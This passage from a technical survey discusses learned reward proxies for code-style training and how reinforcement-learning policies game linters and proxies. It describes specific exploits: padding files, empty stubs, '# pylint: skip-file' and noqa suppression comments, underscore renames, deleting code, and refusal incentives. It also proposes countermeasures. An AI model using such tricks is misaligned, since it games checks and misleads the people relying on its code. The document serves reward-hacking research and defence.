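| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier code reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler is far from exact. Given one correct and one incorrect program, it scores the correct one higher 87.9% of the time, and the top-scoring program in a group is correct about 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues credit its success to a reward that gives different scores to programs the tests score equally.

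The learned reward's advantage more likely came from its graded scores than from correcting for tests that miss bugs. If it were correcting for such tests, its advantage should be larger on synthetic problems, whose tests are weaker. For the 8B policy, the advantage was 1.72 points on one synthetic set and 0.64 on another, compared with 1.55 on the carefully tested problems. For the 14B policy, it was smaller on both synthetic sets than on the carefully tested problems. CodeScaler shows that a learned reward can beat a pass/fail one, but a count of linter findings is already graded, so a fair test for style would compare the proxy with a graded linter reward.

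The other two reward models in the table did worse than the tests. On a larger set of 44,000 problems, some without tests, CodeScaler's training stayed stable, but SkyworkRM's run collapsed as responses kept growing longer, and AceCodeRM's policy got steadily worse.

CodeScaler differs from the others in its training data and in how it scores invalid code. Its training pairs came from a policy undergoing reinforcement learning, so they included code from early and late in a run. As a safeguard, a program that does not parse gets a reward of 0, while any valid program with raw score *z* gets ln(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>), which is always above 0. Adding this safeguard to SkyworkRM raised its policy's score on LiveCodeBench from 18.5 to 20.7, and switching to CodeScaler's reward model raised it further to 24.8.

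The 87.9% figure comes from the same model and problem set as the training pairs, so it is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar code. The 14B policy is better evidence, because CodeScaler learned from an 8B model's programs and still gave the larger model a useful reward.

### Five ways the code can move away from the training data

A proxy's accuracy holds only for code like the code it was tested on. Distribution shift can come from several directions.

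A proxy trained on human code may misjudge the policy's code. In public repositories, a complete set of docstrings may suggest a careful author and therefore few unused imports, but a policy may write docstrings for everything and still leave unused imports in. A proxy that has learned the association will pass too many of the policy's programs. Labelling the policy's own code avoids this problem at the start of training.

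During training, the policy changes in response to the proxy, so its code will become less like the labelled samples. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They note that this study did not involve reinforcement learning and that its relevance to checkers with references is still a hypothesis. In the intervention benchmark, a language-model judge was 67% accurate on examples collected beforehand but about 50% accurate during training.

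If a proxy is trained on projects with an 88-character line limit and then scores code for a project that allows 100, it may wrongly flag any compliant file whose longest line is between 89 and 100 characters. The proxy needs new labels unless it takes the limit as an input.

**Between languages.** Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler to choose the best of eight attempts at each problem in five languages. Compared with a single attempt, this raised success by 8.0 points in Java, 4.1 in Python and 1.2 in JavaScript. They suggest that CodeScaler recognises sound algorithms, which look much the same in any language. Lint rules depend far more on the language. Python's docstring rules, for example, don't apply to JavaScript, and there is no reason to expect a proxy for Pylint to have learned ESLint's rules.

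A proxy can stop matching the linter when the linter's version or configuration changes. For example, a proxy trained on Ruff's old default rules would keep passing code that version 0.16 flags. Configuration can also have a large effect on checkers for mathematical answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that accuracy figures depend on this configuration and that papers almost never report it. A proxy's accuracy is likewise hard to interpret without knowing which linter version and rule set produced its labels.

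### MetaLint: learning to apply a written rule

A proxy might handle changing rules if it took the rule as input along with the code. In *MetaLint*, Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025) built a learned linter that does this. Its prompt describes one rule, gives examples and includes a file. The model then lists the lines that break the rule or reports that there are none. To enforce a new rule, the user changes the prompt.

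Naik and colleagues collected files from public repositories, ran Ruff on them and made about 53,000 training examples covering 50 rules. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate Ruff's answers. The model then wrote five answers to each prompt, and they scored each answer by how well its line numbers matched Ruff's. They used pairs with clearly different scores as training data for DPO, so Ruff's output served as the reward for training the learned linter.

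The evaluation covered rules from the model's training, similar and dissimilar Ruff rules it had not seen, and a harder set that Ruff cannot check. The hard set has 536 hand-checked examples based on 15 Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), the documents that set out changes and recommended practice for Python. One PEP recommends `secrets.choice` over `random.choice` where security matters. A tool that only matches patterns can find every `random.choice` call, but it can't distinguish calls that pick a password from those that pick a colour.

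Detection asks only whether a file breaks the rule. The F-score combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of breaches found. For the version that answers without writing out its reasoning, the detection F-scores were:

| Stage | Rules seen in training | Similar new rules | Dissimilar new rules | Hard PEP rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.7% | 33.5% | 37.6% | 25.9% |
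| After imitation | 82.8% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 83.4% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

The model learned little from imitation beyond the rules in its training set, and its score on the hard rules halved. Most of the generalisation came from DPO. The written rule was also essential, since a model trained on the same examples with only a general instruction to find quality problems scored 0% on the hard set when it had to identify the right kind of violation.

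The result also held for Java. A small Llama model trained on the rules of PMD, a Java analyser, reached a detection F-score of 61.8% on a set of Java practices it had never seen. Transfer in the other direction, from 15 narrow practices to PMD's 269 rules, was weaker.

Finding the right lines was much harder. The version with the 70.4% detection score had a localisation F-score of 25.0% on the hard rules. A second version, which writes out its reasoning first, reached 26.7% on localisation but 64.7% on detection. The paper's summary gives the best figure for each task, 70.4% and 26.7%, but no single model achieved both.

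### MetaLint as a possible reward

Naik and colleagues present MetaLint as a low-compute critic for coding systems. They did not use it to train a policy, but their results still allow some estimates of how it would behave as a reward.

The version without reasoning found 99.8% of breaches of the rules it was trained on, but only 71.6% of its flags were correct. The version with reasoning found 84.5% of breaches, and 86.2% of its flags were correct. Ruff identifies all of these breaches exactly. A classifier trained on one fixed configuration might do better, but the imitation row suggests that it would perform poorly when the rules changed.

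The case for a learned model is stronger on the hard rules, which no linter can check. Without reasoning, MetaLint caught 70.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 24.5% of clean files. With reasoning, it caught 49.6% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. *J*, the first rate minus the second, is therefore about 0.46 without reasoning and 0.45 with it. If the errors were random, either version would still push the policy in the right direction, but with less than half the signal of an exact checker.

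The versions with and without reasoning differ much more when breaches are rare. The benchmark has breaches in 52% of its examples. If only 5% of a policy's programs broke a rule, about 13% of the flags from the version without reasoning would be right, compared with 34% from the version with reasoning. The version with reasoning is more cautious, which makes it the better choice for a reward despite its lower detection F-score. Naik and colleagues report that the false-alarm rate depends on the share of clean files in the DPO data, so a trainer could lower it further by adjusting that share.

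Neither version could support the token-level penalties described earlier. In files with a real violation, on average about 35% of the lines the reasoning version flagged were correct, and it found 22% of the violating lines, so most of the penalty would fall on compliant code. A trainer would do better to apply MetaLint's output to the whole program.

All the test files came from public repositories. Nobody has measured how MetaLint scores code generated by a policy, let alone by one trained for hundreds of steps to raise that score.

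### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling fresh programs from the policy and retraining the proxy on them, the method suggested earlier for slow checkers, also counters drift. The number of programs to label depends on which error is being estimated. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 clean programs. Estimating how often the proxy wrongly passes a program requires programs with breaches, and if only one in 1,000 has any, finding 50 means checking about 50,000. That takes about seven hours of processor time at half a second per program, or more than 800 hours with an analyser that takes a minute.

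Retraining also fixes only the weaknesses that someone has found. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that policies had learned to fool with particular tokens. Training the judge further on those tokens reduced the average number of wrong passes per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses they had seen before. A new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

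A trainer can instead use the exact checker on some steps. In the experiments with faulty checkers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a correct checker on one step in ten turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. At that rate, a proxy replaces at most half of the exact checks.

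Checking for reward errors before training starts takes less work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted which tasks would later produce undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The same check on a style proxy would need only the linter and a few hours, but it cannot reveal errors on code that the policy has not yet started to write.

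Ensembles are less promising. Developers can train several proxies and average their scores, or lower the reward when the proxies disagree. This helps only if the proxies make different mistakes, and those trained on the same labels from a similar base model will share many. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much compute to run, which undermines the main reason for using a proxy.

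Correcting the update for known error rates is cheap. Cai and colleagues invert the earlier formula to recover an unbiased estimate of the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

GRPO's rescaling of each group would cancel this correction, so they apply it afterwards. In their format-dependent experiment, it raised the final score from 17.6 to 31.2, and a variant that needs only *b* reached 31.9. These rates are easy to estimate when the linter is available. However, the method assumes one pair of rates for all programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the variant failed even with the true rates when wrong labels followed a model's own mistakes. Nobody has tested either method on errors that a policy can exploit.

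The last option is to call the linter only when the proxy's predicted probability of compliance is intermediate, say between 0.1 and 0.9. If a tenth of 100,000 programs fall in that range, a linter that takes one minute per program needs about 170 hours instead of 1,670. However, the policy earns the most reward from programs the proxy scores above 0.9, and the linter never checks those.

Checking every flag is a better use of the same linter calls. In the example with one breach per 1,000 programs, the proxy flags about 5% of programs. Running the one-minute analyser on only the flagged programs would take about 85 hours per 100,000 programs generated. It would remove every false alarm, and so most of the base-rate problem. The proxy would still wrongly pass some programs, so the trainer should also send a random sample of passed programs to the linter. None of this is worth doing with a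 linter as fast as Ruff or Pylint.

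## How models game linters and learned proxies

Replacing a learned proxy with the linter removes every disagreement between the two, but a policy can still game the linter itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, call the difference between what developers want and what the reward measures the proxy gap. For a learned proxy of a linter, this gap has two parts:

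$$r^{*} - r_{\text{proxy}} = (r^{*} - r_{\text{linter}}) + (r_{\text{linter}} - r_{\text{proxy}})$$

Here *r*\* is the quality of the code as a good reviewer would judge it. A policy games the linter when it writes worse code that the linter does not flag. It games the proxy when it writes code that the proxy passes and the linter would reject. With a direct linter reward, the last bracket is zero and the other one is unchanged, so the policy can still game the linter. The survey notes that programmatic checkers measure only a narrow part of the goal, although people often assume that rewards from them are safe from hacking.

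### What each formula pays for

Pylint's score divides the findings by the number of statements, so a policy can raise it by adding statements. A five-statement program with two convention findings scores 10 − 10 × 2/5 = 6.0. Fixing one of them raises the score to 8.0, but leaving both and adding 15 clean statements that do nothing useful raises it to 9.0. Padding can also hide an error that crashes the program, since an undefined name counts as five findings but lowers the score of a 100-statement file by only half a point. A policy can avoid Pylint's rule against functions with more than 50 statements by spreading the padding over several functions.

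An empty file has no statements, so the formula would divide by zero and the trainer has to pick a score. Giving it 10 because it has no findings would reward the policy for writing nothing.

Padding a program with extra code does not raise a score based on the number of findings, such as 1/(1+*W*), but deleting code can. If each line has an independent 1% chance of a finding, a 20-line program has no findings 82% of the time, and a 100-line program has none 37% of the time. This gives a policy an incentive to write less code even if it never finds an extreme exploit.

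The extreme exploit is a stub, a function with the right name and no working body:

```python
"""Totals for customer orders."""

def order_total(items, tax_rate):
    """Return the price of all charged items, including tax."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

Pylint reports nothing here because it doesn't flag unused arguments in a function that only raises an exception. Applying Robeyns and Aitchison's published weights gives the stub a reward of 0.70, more than a correct program with one medium-severity finding would earn. They report no model that resorted to stubs, although OLMo's loss of correctness was a step in that direction.

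### Suppression and other cosmetic fixes

A policy can also disable a rule instead of fixing the code. In `orders.py`, adding `# pylint: disable=unused-import` to the line that imports `math` removes that finding, and `# pylint: skip-file` removes all of them. Ruff has `# ruff: noqa` and ESLint has `/* eslint-disable */`. One of these file-level comments raises a file with forty findings to the maximum reward under 1/(1+*W*). Programmers sometimes have good reasons to write suppression comments, so public code contains plenty of them, and a language model trained on that code can produce them without any exploration.

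Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, list six subtler tricks under the heading of style manipulation. Pylint's default rules treat them very differently:

| Trick | What the policy does | Effect on a Pylint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comment flooding | Writes more lines of comment than of code | None, since comments are not statements |
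| Whitespace inflation | Adds blank lines to increase the line count | None, except at the end of a file |
| Verbose names | Uses names like `temporary_intermediate_result_value_holder` | None, unless a line becomes too long |
| Import overload | Imports unused libraries to look sophisticated | Lowers it |
| Docstring padding | Writes long docstrings with no content | Raises it if the docstring was missing |
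| Type hint gaming | Adds complex type annotations that nothing checks at run time | None, though a type checker may report less |

A direct linter reward therefore encourages one of the six, discourages another and mostly doesn't affect the rest. A learned proxy could reward any of them, including the unused imports, if they tended to appear alongside compliant code in its training data.

The list comes from TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions, 249 of them without any cheating. A language model wrote the sessions and three software engineers checked them, so TRACE shows what gaming can look like but not how often policies do it. It also shows that language models are poor at spotting style tricks. Leading models of January 2026 scored between 0.6 and 0.95 out of 1 at identifying the type of hack when it involved tampering with tests, but between 0 and 0.4 for a group of categories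 that includes style manipulation. Deshpande and colleagues found that the models often dismissed poor code as ordinary bad engineering. A trainer who relies on such a model to detect padding will probably miss much of it.

### Training on quality alone

The clearest observed case of deletion comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their system, REAL, trains Qwen2.5-Coder models with PPO on a mixture of a quality reward and a test reward:

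$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

The quality reward is 1 if a detector finds no fault and 0 otherwise. The test reward is the share of unit tests passed, and a program that does not run gets a total reward of −1. According to the paper's overview, the two rewards are averaged, so α is 0.5.

REAL uses two kinds of detector. For security, the researchers wrote an analyser that checks whether user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without a safeguard. They designed it to catch as many faults as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. For maintainability, they used Mypy, a type checker that reports missing type annotations and mismatched types. Type checking is similar to linting but not the same.

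In early experiments with the quality reward alone, the model learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. The penalty for programs that don't run is no protection against this, because an empty file runs without error. Yao and colleagues then compared the rewards on three model sizes. These are the results on 519 programming problems with Mypy as the detector:

| Model | Reward | Passes all tests | Passes Mypy | Passes both |
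|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (untrained) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3B | None (untrained) | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| 3B | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| 3B | Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| 3B | Both | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7B | None (untrained) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
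| 7B | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

On this benchmark, training on the quality reward alone was much riskier for the smallest model than for the larger ones. Nearly all the smallest model's programs passed Mypy, but fewer than one in twenty worked. The larger models lost only two or three points of correctness, and they did far better on the joint measure than the same models trained on tests alone. A capable model can easily add annotations to working code, so the larger ones probably had little to gain from deleting that code.

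The security results are less consistent. On one of the two benchmarks, quality-only training lowered the 3B model's correctness from 28.1% to 15.9% but slightly raised the 7B model's.

Training on tests alone, with no quality reward, can make code less secure. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, it cut the share of the 7B model's programs that passed the security detector from 88.2% to 5.9%. With a combined reward for tests and quality, 100% passed. In one example from the 0.5B model's training on SafeSQL, the quality reward levelled off before the test reward. The model first learned to pass user input to the database safely and only later wrote the correct query.

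Yao and colleagues also replaced the security detector with tests written to expose security faults. On the harder security benchmark, the 7B model then passed both checks on 31.7% of tasks, compared with 61.6% when trained with the detector. But the detector also supplied the final quality scores, which favours the model trained on it. The Mypy results have a similar weakness, because a policy could get the same pass rate by giving every argument the type `Any`, which is compatible with everything.

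### Empty answers and short answers

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, found the same exploit when they trained a model to write secure code with GRPO. The reward was 1 when the security analyser and the other checks found nothing wrong, and the model learned that generating no code is always "secure". They changed the rule so that a response gets the full reward only if it contains secure code. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because the model needs to refuse malicious requests.

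The 0.8 reward for refusing still gives the model an incentive to refuse. If the model writes secure code with probability *p* on some prompt, attempting the task yields an average reward of *p*, so refusing yields more whenever *p* is below 0.8. Liu and colleagues counter this by mixing in ordinary coding problems and harmless security questions, on which refusing gets no reward. Training for style doesn't require rewarding refusals, since a trainer can give 0 to any response without code.

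Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment closest to a pure linter reward, using Ruff itself. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B on MBPP. When penalties for Ruff findings were the only reward, the policy could drift towards shorter programs, which had fewer findings but were not reliably more correct. Adding a test reward reduced this drift, and the combined reward raised first-attempt success by up to 13 percentage points. Skopin and Kotelnikov recommend tracking program length, the severity of findings and runtime error types, because the pass rate alone can fail to show this kind of change.

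These cases differ in how visible the damage is. An empty file is obvious to anyone who opens it, but a program that has lost its input checks and error messages may just look concise. Kadam's review of 628 studies found both policies that emit trivial code and fixes that satisfy the analyser but not reviewers. In his own experiments, revising code using an analyser's feedback left fewer reported issues than best-of-n sampling (drawing *n* programs and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest), but a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model. The models were not trained during this process, so a model can game an analyser just by reading its reports.

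### Overoptimising a learned proxy

Researchers have studied proxy gaming for longer, mostly outside code. The standard account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to compare a reward model's score with true quality throughout training, but human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

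The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, *d*. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this α has nothing to do with REAL's weight. A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β an earlier decline. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives the point at which to stop:

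$$d^{*}_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For best-of-n the divergence depends only on the number of candidates and equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve gives these values:

| Candidates, *n* | Distance, *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
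| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates is hardly better here than choosing the best of four, because a larger pool contains more programs that the proxy badly overrates. Gao and colleagues tried 60,000 candidates, the number in the last row. They had chosen the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the larger run well.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so they remained useful under more optimization. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. A policy five times larger did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

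Gao and colleagues distinguish noise in the proxy from failure on unfamiliar outputs. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Each point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike its training data. For example, a proxy trained where longer answers were usually better will go on rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping.

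Replacing the proxy with a freshly trained one during the run should reduce the decline. If *k* proxies each cover an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the formula predicts that the final gold score will be β*d* log *k* higher. Each additional proxy adds less than the one before, and the noise remains. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to training without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but didn't eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. It is still unclear how the amount of training data affects overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling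 laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of labels but didn't find an explicit law for their effect.

The constants from these studies do not transfer to a proxy for Pylint, because the tasks were general instructions and the gold score had no lower limit, whereas a linter reward usually lies between 0 and 1. The rise and fall of the gold score is the result most likely to carry over, because a linter's proxy must also score unfamiliar code as the policy changes.

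CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues' test-predicting reward model, may favour longer programs. In 347 groups of programs, it gave the highest score to one that failed. These failing programs were 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first in other groups, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In another 166 groups, it gave the lowest score to a program that worked, and these working programs were about half as long as the incorrect ones it ranked last elsewhere. Some of the difference in length may arise because harder problems need longer programs and models fail them more often. If CodeScaler does favour length, it would encourage padding, whereas a direct reward based on the number of linter findings encourages deletion, so a trainer who switches from one to the other should expect the policy's behaviour to change.

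### Checking the proxy at every checkpoint

When a learned proxy approximates a linter, the linter's own output is the gold score. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), the trainer can generate 500 programs from held-out prompts and score them with both the proxy and the linter. At half a second per program, linting all 500 takes about four minutes of processor time.

If both averages rise, training is working. If the proxy's average rises while the linter's stays level, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy's errors. If the linter's average falls, the trainer should go back to an earlier checkpoint. Small changes are weak evidence, since with 500 programs and a compliance rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Even analysers that need more computation can be fast enough for this. In *PurpCode*, Liu and colleagues ran CodeGuru on thousands of snippets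 in under a minute by packing many programs into each request.

Comparing the proxy with the linter shows only the gap between their scores. A policy that learns to write `# pylint: skip-file` may raise both averages, which would look like success on the chart. The trainer also needs measures that the linter cannot provide, such as program length, hidden test results and the number of suppression comments.

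### Correctness gates

A gate is the most direct answer to deletion. A strict gate pays the quality reward only to programs that pass every test. A softer one multiplies the quality reward by the share of tests passed, which gives some credit on problems the policy rarely solves completely. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, both deal with the stub, but they treat programs that almost work differently:

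| Program | No gate | Quality × share of tests passed | Quality only if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub with no findings | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Passes 80% of tests, no findings | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Passes all tests, one medium finding | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Passes all tests, no findings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the softer gate, a program with no findings that passes more than about 55% of its tests still scores higher than a correct program with a medium-severity finding, and only the strict gate ranks the correct program higher.

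A gate that checks only for valid syntax is much weaker. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* gives its Pylint reward to any code that parses, which includes the stub. Functional tests matter in evaluation too. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), which trains on a learned security reward, discounts a program's security score when the code fails its functional tests, so a policy can't score well by writing secure code that does nothing.

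A test gate doesn't stop a policy from adding a suppression comment to a working program or padding the file to raise Pylint's score. A count of findings works better with a gate than a per-statement score does, because a count is mainly exploited by deleting code, which the tests largely prevent, while padding passes them easily. A policy can still delete code the tests don't cover, such as the handling of invalid input.

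Where no tests exist, a trainer can fall back on a minimum length. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) subtracts 3 from the reward of any output that has fewer than 100 tokens and also differs from the reference solution's length by more than 25. The largest possible accuracy reward is 1, so the penalty outweighs anything a trivial answer could earn for accuracy. However, this rule needs a reference solution, and a policy can avoid the penalty by padding the output to 100 tokens. *PurpCode* partly addresses padding with a rule against any string of at least 32 characters that repeats eight times or more.

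### Keeping the policy close to where it started

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, but some exploits require very little movement. Suppose the reference model writes a suppression comment in one program in 1,000. A policy that always writes one adds about ln 1000, or 6.9, to its divergence. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, the penalty for this is about 0.007, while hiding one medium-severity finding raises the quality part of the reward by 0.36. β would have to exceed 0.05 to outweigh that gain, and a penalty that strong would also discourage useful changes, such as adding docstrings.

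REAL used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and its smallest model still collapsed under the quality reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training converge earlier, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping is therefore a reasonable substitute when the linter can be used to choose the checkpoint, as Steenhoek and colleagues did with an analyser. It limits the damage from a weak proxy but doesn't improve the proxy, so the best checkpoint may be only slightly cleaner than the untrained model. It doesn't help when the model games the linter, because the checkpoint with the fewest findings may be the one that games it most.

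Training the policy to imitate good programs before reinforcement learning makes real improvements easier to find, which may be why the stronger models in REAL kept their correctness. But it doesn't change which programs the reward scores highest, so the policy can still learn the exploit if training runs long enough. Imitation can also teach the policy unwanted behavior, as the loss of comments in Steenhoek and colleagues' imitation stage suggests.

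### Closing loopholes and holding rules back

Suppression comments are the easiest exploit to block. Ruff's `--ignore-noqa` option and ESLint's `--no-inline-config` disregard them. With Pylint, the trainer can delete the comments before scoring or give 0 to any program that contains one. Blocking the comments also rules out their legitimate uses, such as keeping an import that only other files use. A coding agent may also be able to edit the linter's configuration file, so the trainer should keep that file outside the agent's reach.

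If this route is closed, a model can still make cosmetic fixes. Pylint ignores unused arguments whose names begin with an underscore, so renaming `tax_rate` to `_tax_rate` removes the warning even though the function still doesn't charge tax. A trainer can block that too, but only after someone has noticed the trick.

Trainers can look for unknown tricks by rewarding compliance with most of the linter's rules and using the rest only for measurement. If a policy shortens overlong lines by giving variables one-letter names, line-length violations will fall and violations of a held-out naming rule will rise. If both fall, the improvement is more likely to be general. *MetaLint* held out rules to test a learned linter, and the same split would work for a policy.

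*HACKTRACE* (2026) gives some support for a separate check, since a policy there learned to evade a text-based detector that penalised it, while other detectors still caught most of its shortcuts. But deleting code or making the linter skip the whole file also removes findings from held-out rules, and no linter rule can detect whether a docstring is useful. The check therefore works only alongside tests, a ban on suppression, and human review of a sample of the programs. Few researchers measure quality this independently. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve.
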